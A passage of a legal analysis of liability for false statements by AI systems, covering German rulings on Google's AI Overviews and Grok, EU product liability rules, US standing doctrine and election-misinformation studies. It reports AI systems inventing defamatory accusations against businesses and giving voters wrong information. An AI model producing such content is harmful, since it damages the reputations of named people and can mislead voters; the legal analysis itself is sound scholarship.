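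One of the judges' two reasons for not extending the 2018 rule to AI Overviews was that the summaries are convenient but not essential, because links already make the internet usable. That reason doesn't distinguish the 2013 ruling, in which the Federal Court of Justice let Google wait for a complaint before acting on autocomplete suggestions, because autocomplete isn't essential either. The Munich court distinguished that ruling more convincingly by arguing that autocomplete offers the user a question, while an AI Overview supplies an answer.

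The other reason was that Google can check a summary against its sources without contacting anyone. That is true of a single summary after a complaint, since an employee could have read the law firm's article in a few minutes. Checking every summary in advance is a much larger task, though the court mentioned automatic controls as a possibility. Xu and colleagues' comparison of AI Overviews with their cited pages suggests that software can probably do at least some of this work.

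The court left open whether Google would have been liable before anyone complained. It said the duty to check might be made to depend on a warning, and noted that Google had received two. Direct interferers can normally be held liable without a warning. Grünecker thinks the court's treatment of complaints may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement it was, because the court refused to limit the duty to obvious infringements. Whether a warning is required may make little difference in practice, since German claimants nearly always send one first, partly because they risk paying the costs if they sue without one and the defendant gives in at once.

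### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on online services, limits the liability of companies that transmit, temporarily store or host information supplied by their users. A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. The Munich court held that Google could not use this protection because it was not acting merely as a host. Like Section 230 in the United States, the protection covers only information that came from somebody else.

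The court added that Google would have lost even if the summaries had counted as other people's content, because Article 6(4) of the DSA lets national courts order a service to end or prevent an infringement. The DSA's protection for hosts therefore matters mainly when a claimant seeks damages. If the publishers later sue for damages, Google will have more reason to dispute that the statements were its own.

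Two other EU laws did not help the publishers. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights over data about themselves, but it does not give companies those rights. The court held that the AI Act allows only a complaint to the authorities in a case like this and does not affect existing claims under national law.

### Users who could have checked

Google argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that people know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a speaker is generally liable for a statement even if further research could disprove it. German courts already applied this reasoning to magazine front pages, which some people read without reading the article inside. If a headline makes a complete statement, a correction inside doesn't necessarily cure it. That puts German law closer to the American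 decision about Kato Kaelin than to the English one about the soap-opera actors. Four months later, Judge Durkin rejected much the same argument from Google in *Keene*.

The judges also found no sign in the summaries that the content might be unreliable. Users had to click a three-dot icon to open a box of information about sources. A plain warning beside the text might have strengthened Google's argument, though perhaps not enough. The court pointed out that a summary would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if readers always had to check it against every link.

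### Free expression

German constitutional law generally protects opinions, even harsh or poorly reasoned ones, but gives little protection to false factual claims that damage someone's reputation. The court classified the accusation that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion because it was mainly a judgment about their conduct, and this classification should have helped Google.

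It didn't, because the opinion rested mostly on the supposed link to the other companies. The publishers had submitted a sworn statement that no link existed, and Google had no real evidence against it. The judges also gave Google's interest in free expression less weight than usual. They reasoned that the opinion came from an algorithm and was not anybody's conviction, so offering it was mainly a commercial activity and only secondarily a contribution to public debate.

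The Munich court took a middle position between the two sides in *Garcia*. It accepted that Google could invoke free expression, but gave that less weight because no person held the opinion. The court weighed only Google's interests against the publishers', which is a problem because consumers also have an interest in learning that a shop treats its customers badly, whether a person or a machine writes the summary. That interest is slight when the accusation rests on a false connection, but it would be substantial if an AI Overview accurately reported hundreds of genuine complaints.

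### What the order prohibits

The court went through the accusations one at a time.

| Statement about the publishers | Classified as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They are known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion | Prohibited, because it rested on a false connection |
| They are connected with two other companies | Fact | Prohibited, because a sworn statement contradicted it |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Prohibited, because Google showed no factual basis |
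| They send bills after calls that never took place | Fact | Prohibited for the parent company, because the source concerned another business |
| They demand payment twice, change names, withhold paid content and can't be reached | Fact | Prohibited, because Google could not show that it was true |
| They work with a debt collector | Fact | Allowed, because the publishers did not show that it was false |
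| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | A conclusion readers might draw | Allowed, because the court found it in neither summary |

The burden of proof decided several of these. American claimants usually have to prove that a statement is false, at least on matters of public concern. In Germany, a speaker who makes a seriously damaging factual claim has to prove that it is true. Google offered the customer reviews as evidence, but the court held that unverified posts by unknown users were not enough. The judgment therefore establishes only that Google couldn't support what its system had written, not that the publishers' customer service was good. Working with a debt collector is ordinary, so the publishers had to disprove that claim themselves, and their sworn statement did not mention it.

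The court held that the statement in the last row of the table appeared in neither summary, yet the screenshot of the first summary ends by warning of a known scam that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and engages in debt collection. Perhaps the judges thought this sentence described the scam and not the publishers, but few readers would notice the distinction.

For each violation, the court can fine Google up to €250,000 or have its managers detained for up to six months. Any fine would go to the state, not the publishers. Google must also pay 80% of the court costs and of the publishers' legal fees, which German law ties to the amount in dispute. Each publisher pays 10% of the court costs.

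Google revised the summaries, but the court still issued the order. Under German law, one infringement creates a presumption that another will follow, and usually only a signed undertaking not to repeat it, backed by a penalty, removes that presumption. Google had not signed one, and it could not guarantee that its algorithms would never produce the same accusations again.

That is a demanding standard for a system that writes new text each time, but German law softens it by letting a court impose a fine only if the company was at fault in breaking the order. If an accusation reappeared even though Google had taken every reasonable precaution, Google could use that as a defence. The court would then have to judge the same sort of filters that Volokh and Grimmelmann discuss in the American cases.

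The order covers the listed statements, and German courts generally extend such orders to statements that are the same in substance, but it would not cover an entirely new accusation. The two summaries appeared six days apart and contained different accusations, so the publishers face a smaller version of Starbuck's problem.

### The Berlin perfume case

On June 1, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in another case about AI Overviews. LG Berlin II (2026) concerned *Duftzwillinge*, or "scent twins", which are cheaper imitations of well-known perfumes. Google users who asked for a twin of a particular brand received a generated list of sellers with links to their websites, both in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, a version of Google search that allows follow-up questions. A company in a perfume and cosmetics group asked the court to prohibit these answers under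 trade mark and unfair competition law. It did not rely on a false statement about itself.

The trade mark claim failed because Google had not "used" the brands in the legal sense. Under EU law, a defendant uses a mark only if it has some control over how the mark appears and employs it in its own commercial communication. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that Google did not use brand names in this sense when it sold them to advertisers as search keywords. The Berlin court reached the same conclusion about the AI answers because a reasonably attentive user would not think that Google had any business connection with the perfumes, and nothing suggested that the answers favoured its advertising customers. Adverts for imitations appeared above some of the summaries, but this did not change the court's conclusion.

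The unfair competition claim failed because the perfume company was not entitled to bring it. German law largely reserves such claims for competitors, and a perfume distributor does not compete with a search engine. The company argued that Google was promoting its competitors. The court replied that Google received no payment for the links in the answers, and that any extra sales of imitations were only a side effect.

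Commentators disagree about whether the two judgments conflict. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* describes the Berlin result as the opposite of Munich's. Grünecker also thinks the courts view the search company's role markedly differently, and prefers Berlin's view because it preserves the traditional line between intermediaries and authors. *KI Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the judgments do not necessarily conflict, because the perfume answers largely stayed within the content of the search results while the Munich summaries went beyond it.

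SKW Schwarz is right about the outcomes. Google can be the author of a sentence without using the brand named in it as a trade mark, just as a journalist can review a perfume without selling it. The perfume company had also made clear that it was not accusing Google of ignoring a complaint, so the Berlin judges had no reason to consider what a warning requires.

The Berlin judges' reasoning is harder to reconcile with Munich's. They wrote that users see AI answers as a new format for search results and do not expect Google to create its own content, even if the AI does not expressly refer to its source. They also thought that the answers depended on what other people had published and that Google had no decisive influence over them. The Munich judges had held that *only* Google could influence the algorithms. Both courts were making general statements about the same product, and Google can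 quote the Berlin court's in its next defamation case.

They should not help it much there. If the Berlin court was right that users take an AI Overview to be a summary of other websites, a user who reads that Verlagshaus24 runs subscription traps will assume that some website has reported this. That makes the accusation more believable, as Durkin reasoned about the link in *Keene*. The court's point about influence has a similar weakness, because what other people have published may explain which perfume sellers appear in a list, but not a business connection that nobody had published.

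### Grok in Hamburg and a surgeon in Frankfurt

A Hamburg court had already acted in September 2025 against a false statement by xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers questions publicly through its own account on X. Grok had posted that Campact, a German campaign organisation, received taxpayers' money. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, the court issued a temporary injunction requiring xAI to ensure that its AI no longer made this claim.

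The case was simpler than one about a private chat because Campact could point to a post that anyone on X could read. The public post also made it easier to sue an American company in Germany. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court accepted jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association, not because X and Grok were generally available in the country.

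The other early ruling, also from September 2025, came from Frankfurt, where a surgeon sued over an AI Overview that he considered medically wrong. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the court accepted in principle that an objectively incorrect summary could unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed the case because this summary was not false. The claim rested on competition law, not on reputation. Such a claim could help a business that loses customers because Google misdescribes what it sells without writing anything false about the business itself. American defamation law offers that business little, because the false statement has to be about the claimant.

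Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, adds a May 2026 decision by the higher regional court in Hamm, which based a similar duty on unfair competition law. He sees the courts converging on the same result on different legal grounds. That goes too far, since he does not mention Berlin, Frankfurt dismissed the claim, and Hamburg and Munich granted only preliminary orders. But the courts in Hamburg and Munich both held a provider responsible for a false statement about the claimant, and neither accepted the excuse that a machine had written it.

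### Google's appeal

Google said it would appeal the Munich judgment, which was not yet final when Connor (2026) reported on it on June 12 in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. No decision on an appeal seems to have appeared by early December. The publishers can enforce the order in the meantime.

The appeal is unlikely to settle the question for Germany because it would end at the higher regional court in Munich. German procedure does not allow preliminary injunction cases to reach the Federal Court of Justice. Either side could get around this limit with an ordinary lawsuit over the same statements, since the publishers can file one and Google can ask the court to make them do so. The Hamm case may reach the Federal Court of Justice sooner because, according to Vetrugno, the court in Hamm gave permission for an appeal there. A ruling on unfair competition would not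 bind courts deciding claims about reputation, but they would probably follow any view the Federal Court of Justice expressed on whose statement a generated answer is.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

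The directive does not cover harm to reputation as such. Only individuals can claim under it, which would exclude the Munich publishers, and they can claim only for death, personal injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, pure economic loss and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. Someone who lost a job because an AI Overview called her a thief would have suffered pure economic loss, so she would still need to rely on national law on reputation.

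A person who developed depression after a false accusation may have one indirect route. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to mental health, so she could argue that defective software injured her. She would have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts usually apply that test to dangers to a product's users and bystanders, and may be reluctant to extend it to what a program writes about somebody.

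Readers who act on bad advice have a better chance, because a physical injury clearly counts. But the preamble also states that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. The Court of Justice took a similar view of the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have printed *minutes*. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, and the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product.

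An AI company will compare its chatbot to that newspaper, and the injured reader will reply, as in the American debate over *Winter*, that the chatbot produced the advice itself. The directive's wording allows either reading.

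## TransUnion v. Ramirez: who has standing to sue over a false statement

Most claimants so far found a false statement about themselves and could point to someone else who had read it. Many generated falsehoods have no such claimant. For example, a model might call a woman a thief if asked about her, but nobody has asked yet. Or it might give voters the wrong deadline, which defames no one. In US federal courts, whether anyone can sue in these cases depends on standing.

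Article III of the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies", from which the Supreme Court has derived three requirements. The claimant must have an injury that is concrete, personal, and actual or imminent. The defendant must probably have caused it. A court order, such as an award of damages, must be likely to remedy it. In the leading decision, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court gave the example of a factory in Maine that illegally pollutes nearby land. The landowner can sue, but an unharmed person in Hawaii can't, even if Congress passes a law letting anyone sue.

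Standing rarely adds an obstacle in an ordinary defamation case, because the claimant has to prove publication anyway. Standing matters more when a legislature creates a new right to sue over inaccurate information, or when lawyers sue on behalf of thousands of people. The Supreme Court's two main decisions arose from such a law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The act requires companies that sell reports on people's creditworthiness to follow reasonable procedures to keep the reports accurate. If a company wilfully breaks the act's rules, the person concerned can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, plus punitive damages.

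### Spokeo and the flattering profile

Spokeo runs a website that assembles profiles of people from public records and other databases. Thomas Robins found that his profile described him as a married father in his fifties with a job, a graduate degree and a comfortable income. He said all of this was wrong. He was looking for work, and he argued that the profile made him seem overqualified and less willing to move.

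In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court did not decide whether this was enough. It sent the case back because the appeals court had asked only whether the injury was personal to Robins, and not whether it was concrete. The Court held that breaking the statute was not automatically an injury, since an error such as a wrong postcode would seldom hurt anyone. But an intangible harm could count if it closely resembled one for which American courts had traditionally allowed lawsuits. In 2017 the appeals court held that Robins's injury was concrete, since employers may care about an applicant's age, family and education.

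Robins probably could not have sued for defamation, because saying that a man is married and has a degree doesn't normally damage his reputation. Many of the errors chatbots make about people are also unlikely to damage their reputations. Under *Spokeo*, a law could still cover such an error, as long as the error could make a real difference to the person's life.

### The terrorist list

In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, began offering businesses an extra check against a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Americans generally may not do business with anyone on the list. TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people.

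Sergio Ramirez was one of them. In February 2011 he tried to buy a Nissan in Dublin, California, and a salesman refused because Ramirez's name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, it sent him a copy without the alert, and then a separate letter about the possible match. He cancelled a trip to Mexico.

He sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 under the statute and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced this to about $40 million. But both sides had agreed before trial that TransUnion had sent alerts about only 1,853 of these people to potential creditors during the seven months covered by the case.

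In June 2021 the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only those 1,853 had standing to claim damages for TransUnion's careless procedures, because their injury resembled defamation. TransUnion objected that its reports had called them only "potential" matches, which was literally true, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied that the resemblance did not have to be exact. A provider that hedges an accusation with "may" or "possibly" therefore can't count on the hedge to defeat standing.

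The other 6,332 had misleading alerts in their files, but had not shown that any business received them. Kavanaugh compared such an alert to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer: "A letter that is not sent does not harm anyone". The risk that TransUnion might send the alerts later could support a request for an injunction if it was imminent and substantial, but not a claim for damages. Two other claims, about how TransUnion had divided information between its mailings, failed for everyone except Ramirez because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened the envelopes.

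At the appeals court's figure of about $4,921 a person, removing the 6,332 would reduce the award from roughly $40 million to $9 million.

### A report that nobody read

The Supreme Court did not have to decide whether someone has standing if a business receives a false report about them but doesn't notice the accusation. That question reached a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, in *Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc.* (2024). Marco Fernandez had returned from a US Navy deployment and applied for a flat in Maryland. RentGrow's tenant screening report listed one "possible match" on the same Treasury list, a Mexican man with a different first name who was seven years older.

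The landlord's senior property manager reviewed the report, but she testified that she wasn't sure what OFAC, the Treasury office's abbreviation, meant and didn't know whether she had ever looked at that section of any report. She first rejected Fernandez over criminal records that belonged to someone else, then approved him two days later when he explained the mistake.

The appeals court held that somebody had to read the accusation and understand what it meant, because sending the report could not by itself have harmed Fernandez's reputation. Courts can often infer this when a business specifically requests and pays for a report, since someone there has probably read it, but in this case the manager's testimony contradicted the inference. Judge Paul Niemeyer agreed but called it "a close call".

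The court also said the alert might have injured Fernandez without anyone reading it, if it had counted against him in an assessment that the landlord considered. Suppose an employer's software queries a chatbot about each applicant and turns the answers into a score. A false accusation could lower an applicant's score without anyone reading it. Under the court's reasoning, that applicant would have standing, although she might still struggle to prove publication in a defamation suit.

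*Fernandez* also makes class actions harder. If every member of a class must show that someone read and understood the statement, a judge may decide that the individual questions outweigh the common ones. The appeals court cancelled the certification of Fernandez's class and told the trial judge to reconsider it.

### Ten thousand people and two hundred questions

Suppose a chatbot would falsely say that a person had a criminal record if someone asked about any of 10,000 people. So far, users have asked about 200 of them, and the chatbot has made the accusation each time. Suppose also that a law entitles each victim to $1,000. The following breakdown is invented, but each group is likely to exist.

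| Who has asked about the person | People | Standing to claim damages in federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9,800 | No |
| Only the person concerned | 40 | Probably not, because nobody else read the answer |
| Only an automated test whose results no one read | 10 | No, unless the answer affected a decision |
| Another person, who read and understood the answer | 150 | Yes |

The 9,800 have a weaker case for standing than the people in TransUnion's files. TransUnion had at least stored an alert about each of those people, whereas the chatbot has not yet generated the false statements about the 9,800.

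The 40 who looked themselves up might argue that what they found frightened them. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether distress at a known risk could count as an injury. The 6,332 class members could not use this argument because they had not shown that they knew about the alerts.

The 150 would have standing even if their readers did not believe the accusation, since the Fourth Circuit requires no further harm once somebody has understood it. Mark Walters could have met this test, because his friend the journalist read and understood what ChatGPT had written about him, but he lost for other reasons. It is also easier to infer that somebody read the accusation against the 150 than the last pages of a tenant report, because the answer responded directly to the reader's own question. The inference is weaker if the accusation appeared in the hidden part of a long search summary.

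The 9,800 might instead ask a court to order the company to correct the chatbot. They would need to show that someone was likely to ask it about them soon. In *TransUnion*, creditors had received alerts about 23% of the class within seven months, compared with 2% here, and the majority still thought the risk to the others too speculative. Someone about to run for office or apply for jobs would have better evidence of a risk than the average member.

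It is also hard to know that the 10,000 exist. An outside researcher could find out by asking about each of them and reading the answers, but showing the researcher a false answer might itself count as publishing it. Courts often refuse to count a publication that the claimant or the claimant's agent invited, but an independent researcher is neither. Even so, a court would probably be reluctant to award much in damages, since the researcher was looking for falsehoods and had no dealings with the people named.

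### Finding the readers in the provider's logs

Even the 150 may never learn that they have a claim, because the people who read the false accusations about them have little reason to tell them. The 150 can run the same query themselves, but a false answer would prove only that the model can generate the accusation, not that anyone else received it.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers find out who has obtained their report in the past year, or the past two years for employers. A business that rejects somebody because of a report has to tell them. No comparable American rule requires a chatbot's provider to list the users who have asked about a named person. It is also unclear whether the provider of a general-purpose chatbot counts as a credit-reporting company, since the act covers businesses that supply information for purposes such as lending and hiring.

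The provider's logs would be the best evidence that someone read the false statement. A typical record includes the question, the answer, the time and the user's account. But claimants normally get access to the logs only through discovery, and to reach discovery they have to give the court a reason to think the statement had a reader. The chatbot's figure of 2.8 million users helped Starbuck meet that requirement in Delaware, but a federal court would probably want stronger evidence, such as one witness who had seen the answer. A few states offer another route. Texas, for example, allows a judge to order testimony before a lawsuit to investigate a possible claim.

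Courts have found ways to address the serious privacy objection to searching other people's conversations. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it for copyright infringement. A search for one person's name would yield far fewer conversations, but it could miss those in which the user misspelled the name or uploaded a CV, and it would return conversations about other people with the same name.

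Companies also routinely delete some conversations, and the duty to preserve evidence usually begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. A person who discovers a false answer therefore has a reason to write to the company at once, apart from the effect of a warning on actual malice. If the company then loses the records, a court might presume that they would have helped her, much as the judge in *Forrest v. Meta* did with missing advertising data.

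### For and against strict standing

The majority in *TransUnion* defended its rule mainly on separation-of-powers grounds. Officials who enforce the law choose which violations to pursue and answer to the public for those choices, while private claimants and their lawyers do not. Kavanaugh argued that without a requirement of real harm, Congress could give every American $100 whenever any business broke a pollution law. He also noted that many of the 6,332 class members would first have learned of their "injury" when a cheque arrived.

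That argument is stronger for language models than for credit files. TransUnion had a finite number of alerts, but a model can produce false statements about almost anyone if asked the right question. If a law awarded $1,000 for every false statement a model could produce, total damages would depend largely on how many names the claimants' lawyers tested.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the main dissent, and the Court's three liberal justices joined him. He argued that for most of American history, a person whose own legal right had been violated could sue without showing further harm. In 1790 the First Congress let copyright holders recover fixed sums even if they had lost no money. Plaintiffs had to prove damage only when the duty was owed to the whole community, and the Supreme Court did not use the phrase "injury in fact" until 1970. The credit-reporting act created duties to particular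 consumers, so on this view all 8,185 class members could sue. Thomas accused the majority of taking from Congress the decision about which harms deserve a remedy.

Justices Clarence Thomas and Elena Kagan, who both dissented, also disagreed with the majority about the facts. Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. Thomas pointed out that TransUnion had lost a similar case before, after its software matched a woman born in 1944 with one born in 1971. The company responded by changing "match" to "potential match" and requiring identical names, but it still didn't compare dates of birth. Careless matching may remain profitable if a company has to pay only the victims who can prove that someone else saw the false report.

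The majority seems right that an answer nobody has requested does no harm that warrants damages. Its treatment of missing evidence is harder to defend. The parties' agreement covered only seven of the 46 months for which the class claimed damages. All 8,185 class members had requested their files, which people often do when they are about to borrow money, so creditors had probably received many more alerts than the agreement covered. The Court called this "a serious argument" but insisted on proof. If courts require the same proof in chatbot cases, plaintiffs will lose even when other people did read the false statements about them, because only the company has a record of those readers. Requiring providers to keep logs and search them on request would address that problem without awarding damages to the 9,800.

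### State courts and removal

Article III binds only federal courts. State courts can hear claims under both federal and state law, and may apply looser rules on who can sue. Thomas therefore suggested in a footnote that the ruling might hurt TransUnion more than it helped, because class actions like this one could move to state courts and stay there.

State courts can be as strict as federal courts about standing. ARM Compliance Digest's *California Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of FCRA Suit for Lack of Standing* (2024) describes a case in which claimants sought fixed damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The California court accepted that they didn't have to prove actual harm to receive these damages, but held that they still needed an injury to sue.

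Defendants often prefer federal court, and can usually move ("remove") a case there if it involves federal law or, in many cases, if the parties come from different states. A defendant who removes a case must show that the federal court has jurisdiction, so one whose best argument is that nobody was hurt faces an awkward choice between making that argument and keeping the case in federal court. If the claimant lacks standing, the federal judge must generally send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it.

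In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), two customers sued a car park operator in an Illinois state court for printing the expiry dates of their bank cards on receipts. The company removed the case to federal court, then asked the judge to dismiss it because the customers had suffered no concrete injury. An appeals court agreed that they had not alleged one, but sent the case back to the state court rather than dismissing it. An AI company that removed a class action and then relied on *TransUnion* could expect the same result.

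This wouldn't help the 9,800 in an ordinary defamation case, because state law also requires publication. It would matter if a state legislature entitled people to a fixed sum when a company's system is prone to make false accusations about them. Federal courts could not hear claims from people if no one else had read an accusation about them, but the state's courts might be able to.

### Falsehoods about no one in particular

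The claimants in *Spokeo* and *TransUnion* could at least show that the false information was about them. Defamation law also requires this, under what American lawyers call the "of and concerning" rule, and Judge Adams listed it among the elements in Starbuck's case. The statement doesn't have to name the claimant if readers would know who was meant. The Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *Sullivan*, holding that criticism of the Montgomery police was not an attack on the commissioner who supervised them.

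Courts usually don't treat a statement about a group as referring to its individual members unless the group is small. In *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait* (1952), a book had made sexual insinuations about the staff of a Dallas department store. A federal court let 15 of the 25 salesmen sue but rejected a claim by 30 of the 382 saleswomen, because no reasonable reader would think the book referred to each woman in so large a group. The limit isn't fixed, though courts often mention 25 people. If a chatbot falsely accuses the five members of a county election board of destroying ballots, each of them may have a claim, but no individual poll worker has one if it accuses "poll workers in Texas".

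States have sometimes punished speech attacking large groups as a crime. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld the conviction of a man who had distributed racist leaflets in Chicago, but the decision gave nobody a right to damages. The Court has never formally overruled it, though *Sullivan* and later cases have undermined most of its reasoning.

Wrong information about voting often concerns no person or group. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR, describes a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, before that year's midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the test, reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) that 13.9%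 of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or factually wrong. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported similar results on the website.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a separate study in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. That category is broader than wrong answers, since an answer can leave something out and still be accurate.

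Only 5.9% of the October answers could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step, and this smaller figure is more useful for deciding who could sue. But these answers went to researchers, who took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the nonprofit's test doesn't show that anyone lost the chance to vote. It measures what answers voters were likely to get from the products, much as TransUnion's files recorded what information lenders were likely to get from the company.

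A woman who missed the election because of such an answer would have a real injury. Courts have recognised the loss of a vote as an injury since at least *Ashby v. White* (1703), in which an Englishman recovered damages from officials who had refused his vote, even though his candidates won. But she would have difficulty finding a legal claim that covers her injury. The usual American rules on negligent misinformation compensate people who lose money or suffer physical harm, and she has done neither. She would also have to prove that she would otherwise have voted, and the company would ask why she had not checked the official website.

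Someone who follows false health advice and falls ill is better placed to show standing, because physical harm is plainly a concrete injury. A reader who ignores the advice has no injury to sue over.

### Orders against future errors

Damages are a poor remedy in these cases, so a claimant might ask a court to order the company to fix its product. To seek that order, she must show that she is likely to be injured in the future, and a past injury is weak evidence of that. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a motorist during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court let him seek damages but not an order against the practice, because he could not show that officers were likely to choke *him* again.

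The Court applied the same reasoning to online speech in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). According to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressured platforms to censor them, and the Court held 6–3 that they lacked standing to seek an injunction. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, so the claimants could not show that the government had caused most of the past removals or would probably cause more. She also rejected a general right to sue over the censorship of other people's posts because it would let almost any user bring a case.

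Causation would be easier to prove against a chatbot company, because its own system writes the answer. Proving a likely future injury would be much harder, since a voter would have to show that she would probably ask about voting again, get a wrong answer, and act on it. This is less believable once she has sued, because she now knows that the chatbot makes mistakes.

Courts disagree about whether consumers who already know a label is misleading can seek an order against it. In *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018), the Ninth Circuit let a woman seek an order against the label "flushable" on wipes that she said were not flushable. She wanted to buy wipes again but could no longer trust the label, and the court accepted this as a continuing injury. In a 2020 case about half-empty pasta boxes, the Second Circuit held that buyers who had discovered the empty space were unlikely to be deceived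 by it again. A chatbot user seeking a similar order would therefore have a stronger claim to standing in federal court in California than in New York.

Suing through an organisation may not help. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a group of doctors opposed to abortion could not create standing by spending its own money to oppose the government's approval of an abortion drug. A voting-rights group that pays for leaflets correcting chatbots' errors would face the same objection. It might have a better argument if wrong answers directly disrupted a service it already provided, such as a voter helpline.

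Researchers who test chatbots could cite *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). A Black woman had asked about flats to check whether an estate agency discriminated, and it falsely told her that none were available. The Supreme Court held that she could sue, even though she had never intended to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gave her a right to truthful information about housing. Congress could pass a similar law about elections. But the woman in *Havens* was also a victim of racial discrimination, and the majority in *TransUnion* stated that being denied information is not enough for standing unless it has some adverse effect, which a researcher who already knows when the polls close has not suffered.

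Even a claimant with standing would need to propose a workable order. The Munich court could list particular accusations against two publishers, but an order to "give accurate voting information" would be too vague to enforce, and one listing the correct rules for every county would soon be out of date.

### Careless speech

Some falsehoods may do harm that is too small for any one person to notice. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) call such output "careless speech" in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They worry more about small inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers delivered in a confident tone than about obvious hallucinations, which people may catch. A student who reads a slightly wrong account of a historical event suffers no injury that a court would recognise. But the researchers argue that if millions of people read similar accounts,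 shared knowledge gradually becomes less reliable and less varied.

The idea of careless speech draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, whereas a liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it. Wachter and colleagues argue that language models are trained to be convincing and helpful, and are truthful only incidentally, because their most likely answer is whatever appears most often in the training text. Careless speech therefore differs from disinformation, which someone spreads on purpose, and from libel, which damages an identifiable person.

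Wachter and colleagues examined EU law and found few duties to tell the truth, most of which bind particular professions or public bodies. Scimex's *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI* describes chatbots as covered by neither the rules for platforms nor the rules for people. The researchers propose a new duty for providers of general-purpose models to minimise careless speech by aligning their models with reliable knowledge and drawing on a wide and representative range of sources. They want public, democratic processes to guide this so that a few companies don't decide what is true. According to the University of Oxford (2024), they also recommend building fact-checking and confidence scores into outputs.

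Their account is useful because it describes a harm that almost never gives anyone standing to sue, but it is less clear how anyone would enforce the duty. The researchers acknowledge that the damage is hard to measure, so it would also be hard to tell whether a company had done enough. Whether an answer is "oversimplified" is a matter of judgement, and a good answer to a child leaves out most of what a historian would include. In the United States, a general duty to be truthful would also conflict with *Alvarez*, at least if courts treat generated text as speech.

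The proposal for confidence scores is more practical. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could often estimate fairly well whether their own answers were correct, although Wachter and colleagues wrote that models have no internal conception of confidence. A law could require providers to show such estimates for a limited set of questions with official answers, such as voting deadlines, and an auditor could check the estimates against the official record. If Congress passed such a law, readers who had suffered no harm still couldn't enforce it in federal court, so public authorities would have to do most of the enforcement.

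## Wolf River Electric v. Google and Battle v. Microsoft: what a lawsuit costs

A claimant with standing still has to pay for the lawsuit. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company with a staff lawyer, says false AI Overviews cost it millions of dollars in sales and is suing Google in state court. Jeffery Battle, whom Microsoft's Bing confused with a convicted terrorist, sued without a lawyer, and a judge sent his case to private arbitration. A person with ordinary losses would probably spend more on an American lawsuit than she could win.

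### The lawsuit against Wolf River that did not exist

Wolf River has about 200 employees, according to Haynes Boone. On September 2, 2024, some of them found an AI Overview stating that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses in 2022 and 2024, but never Wolf River. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint, describes several versions of the false report. One implied that Wolf River had been part of settlements returning more than $300,000 to consumers. Others included instructions for complaining to the attorney general, and the company says several customers complained.

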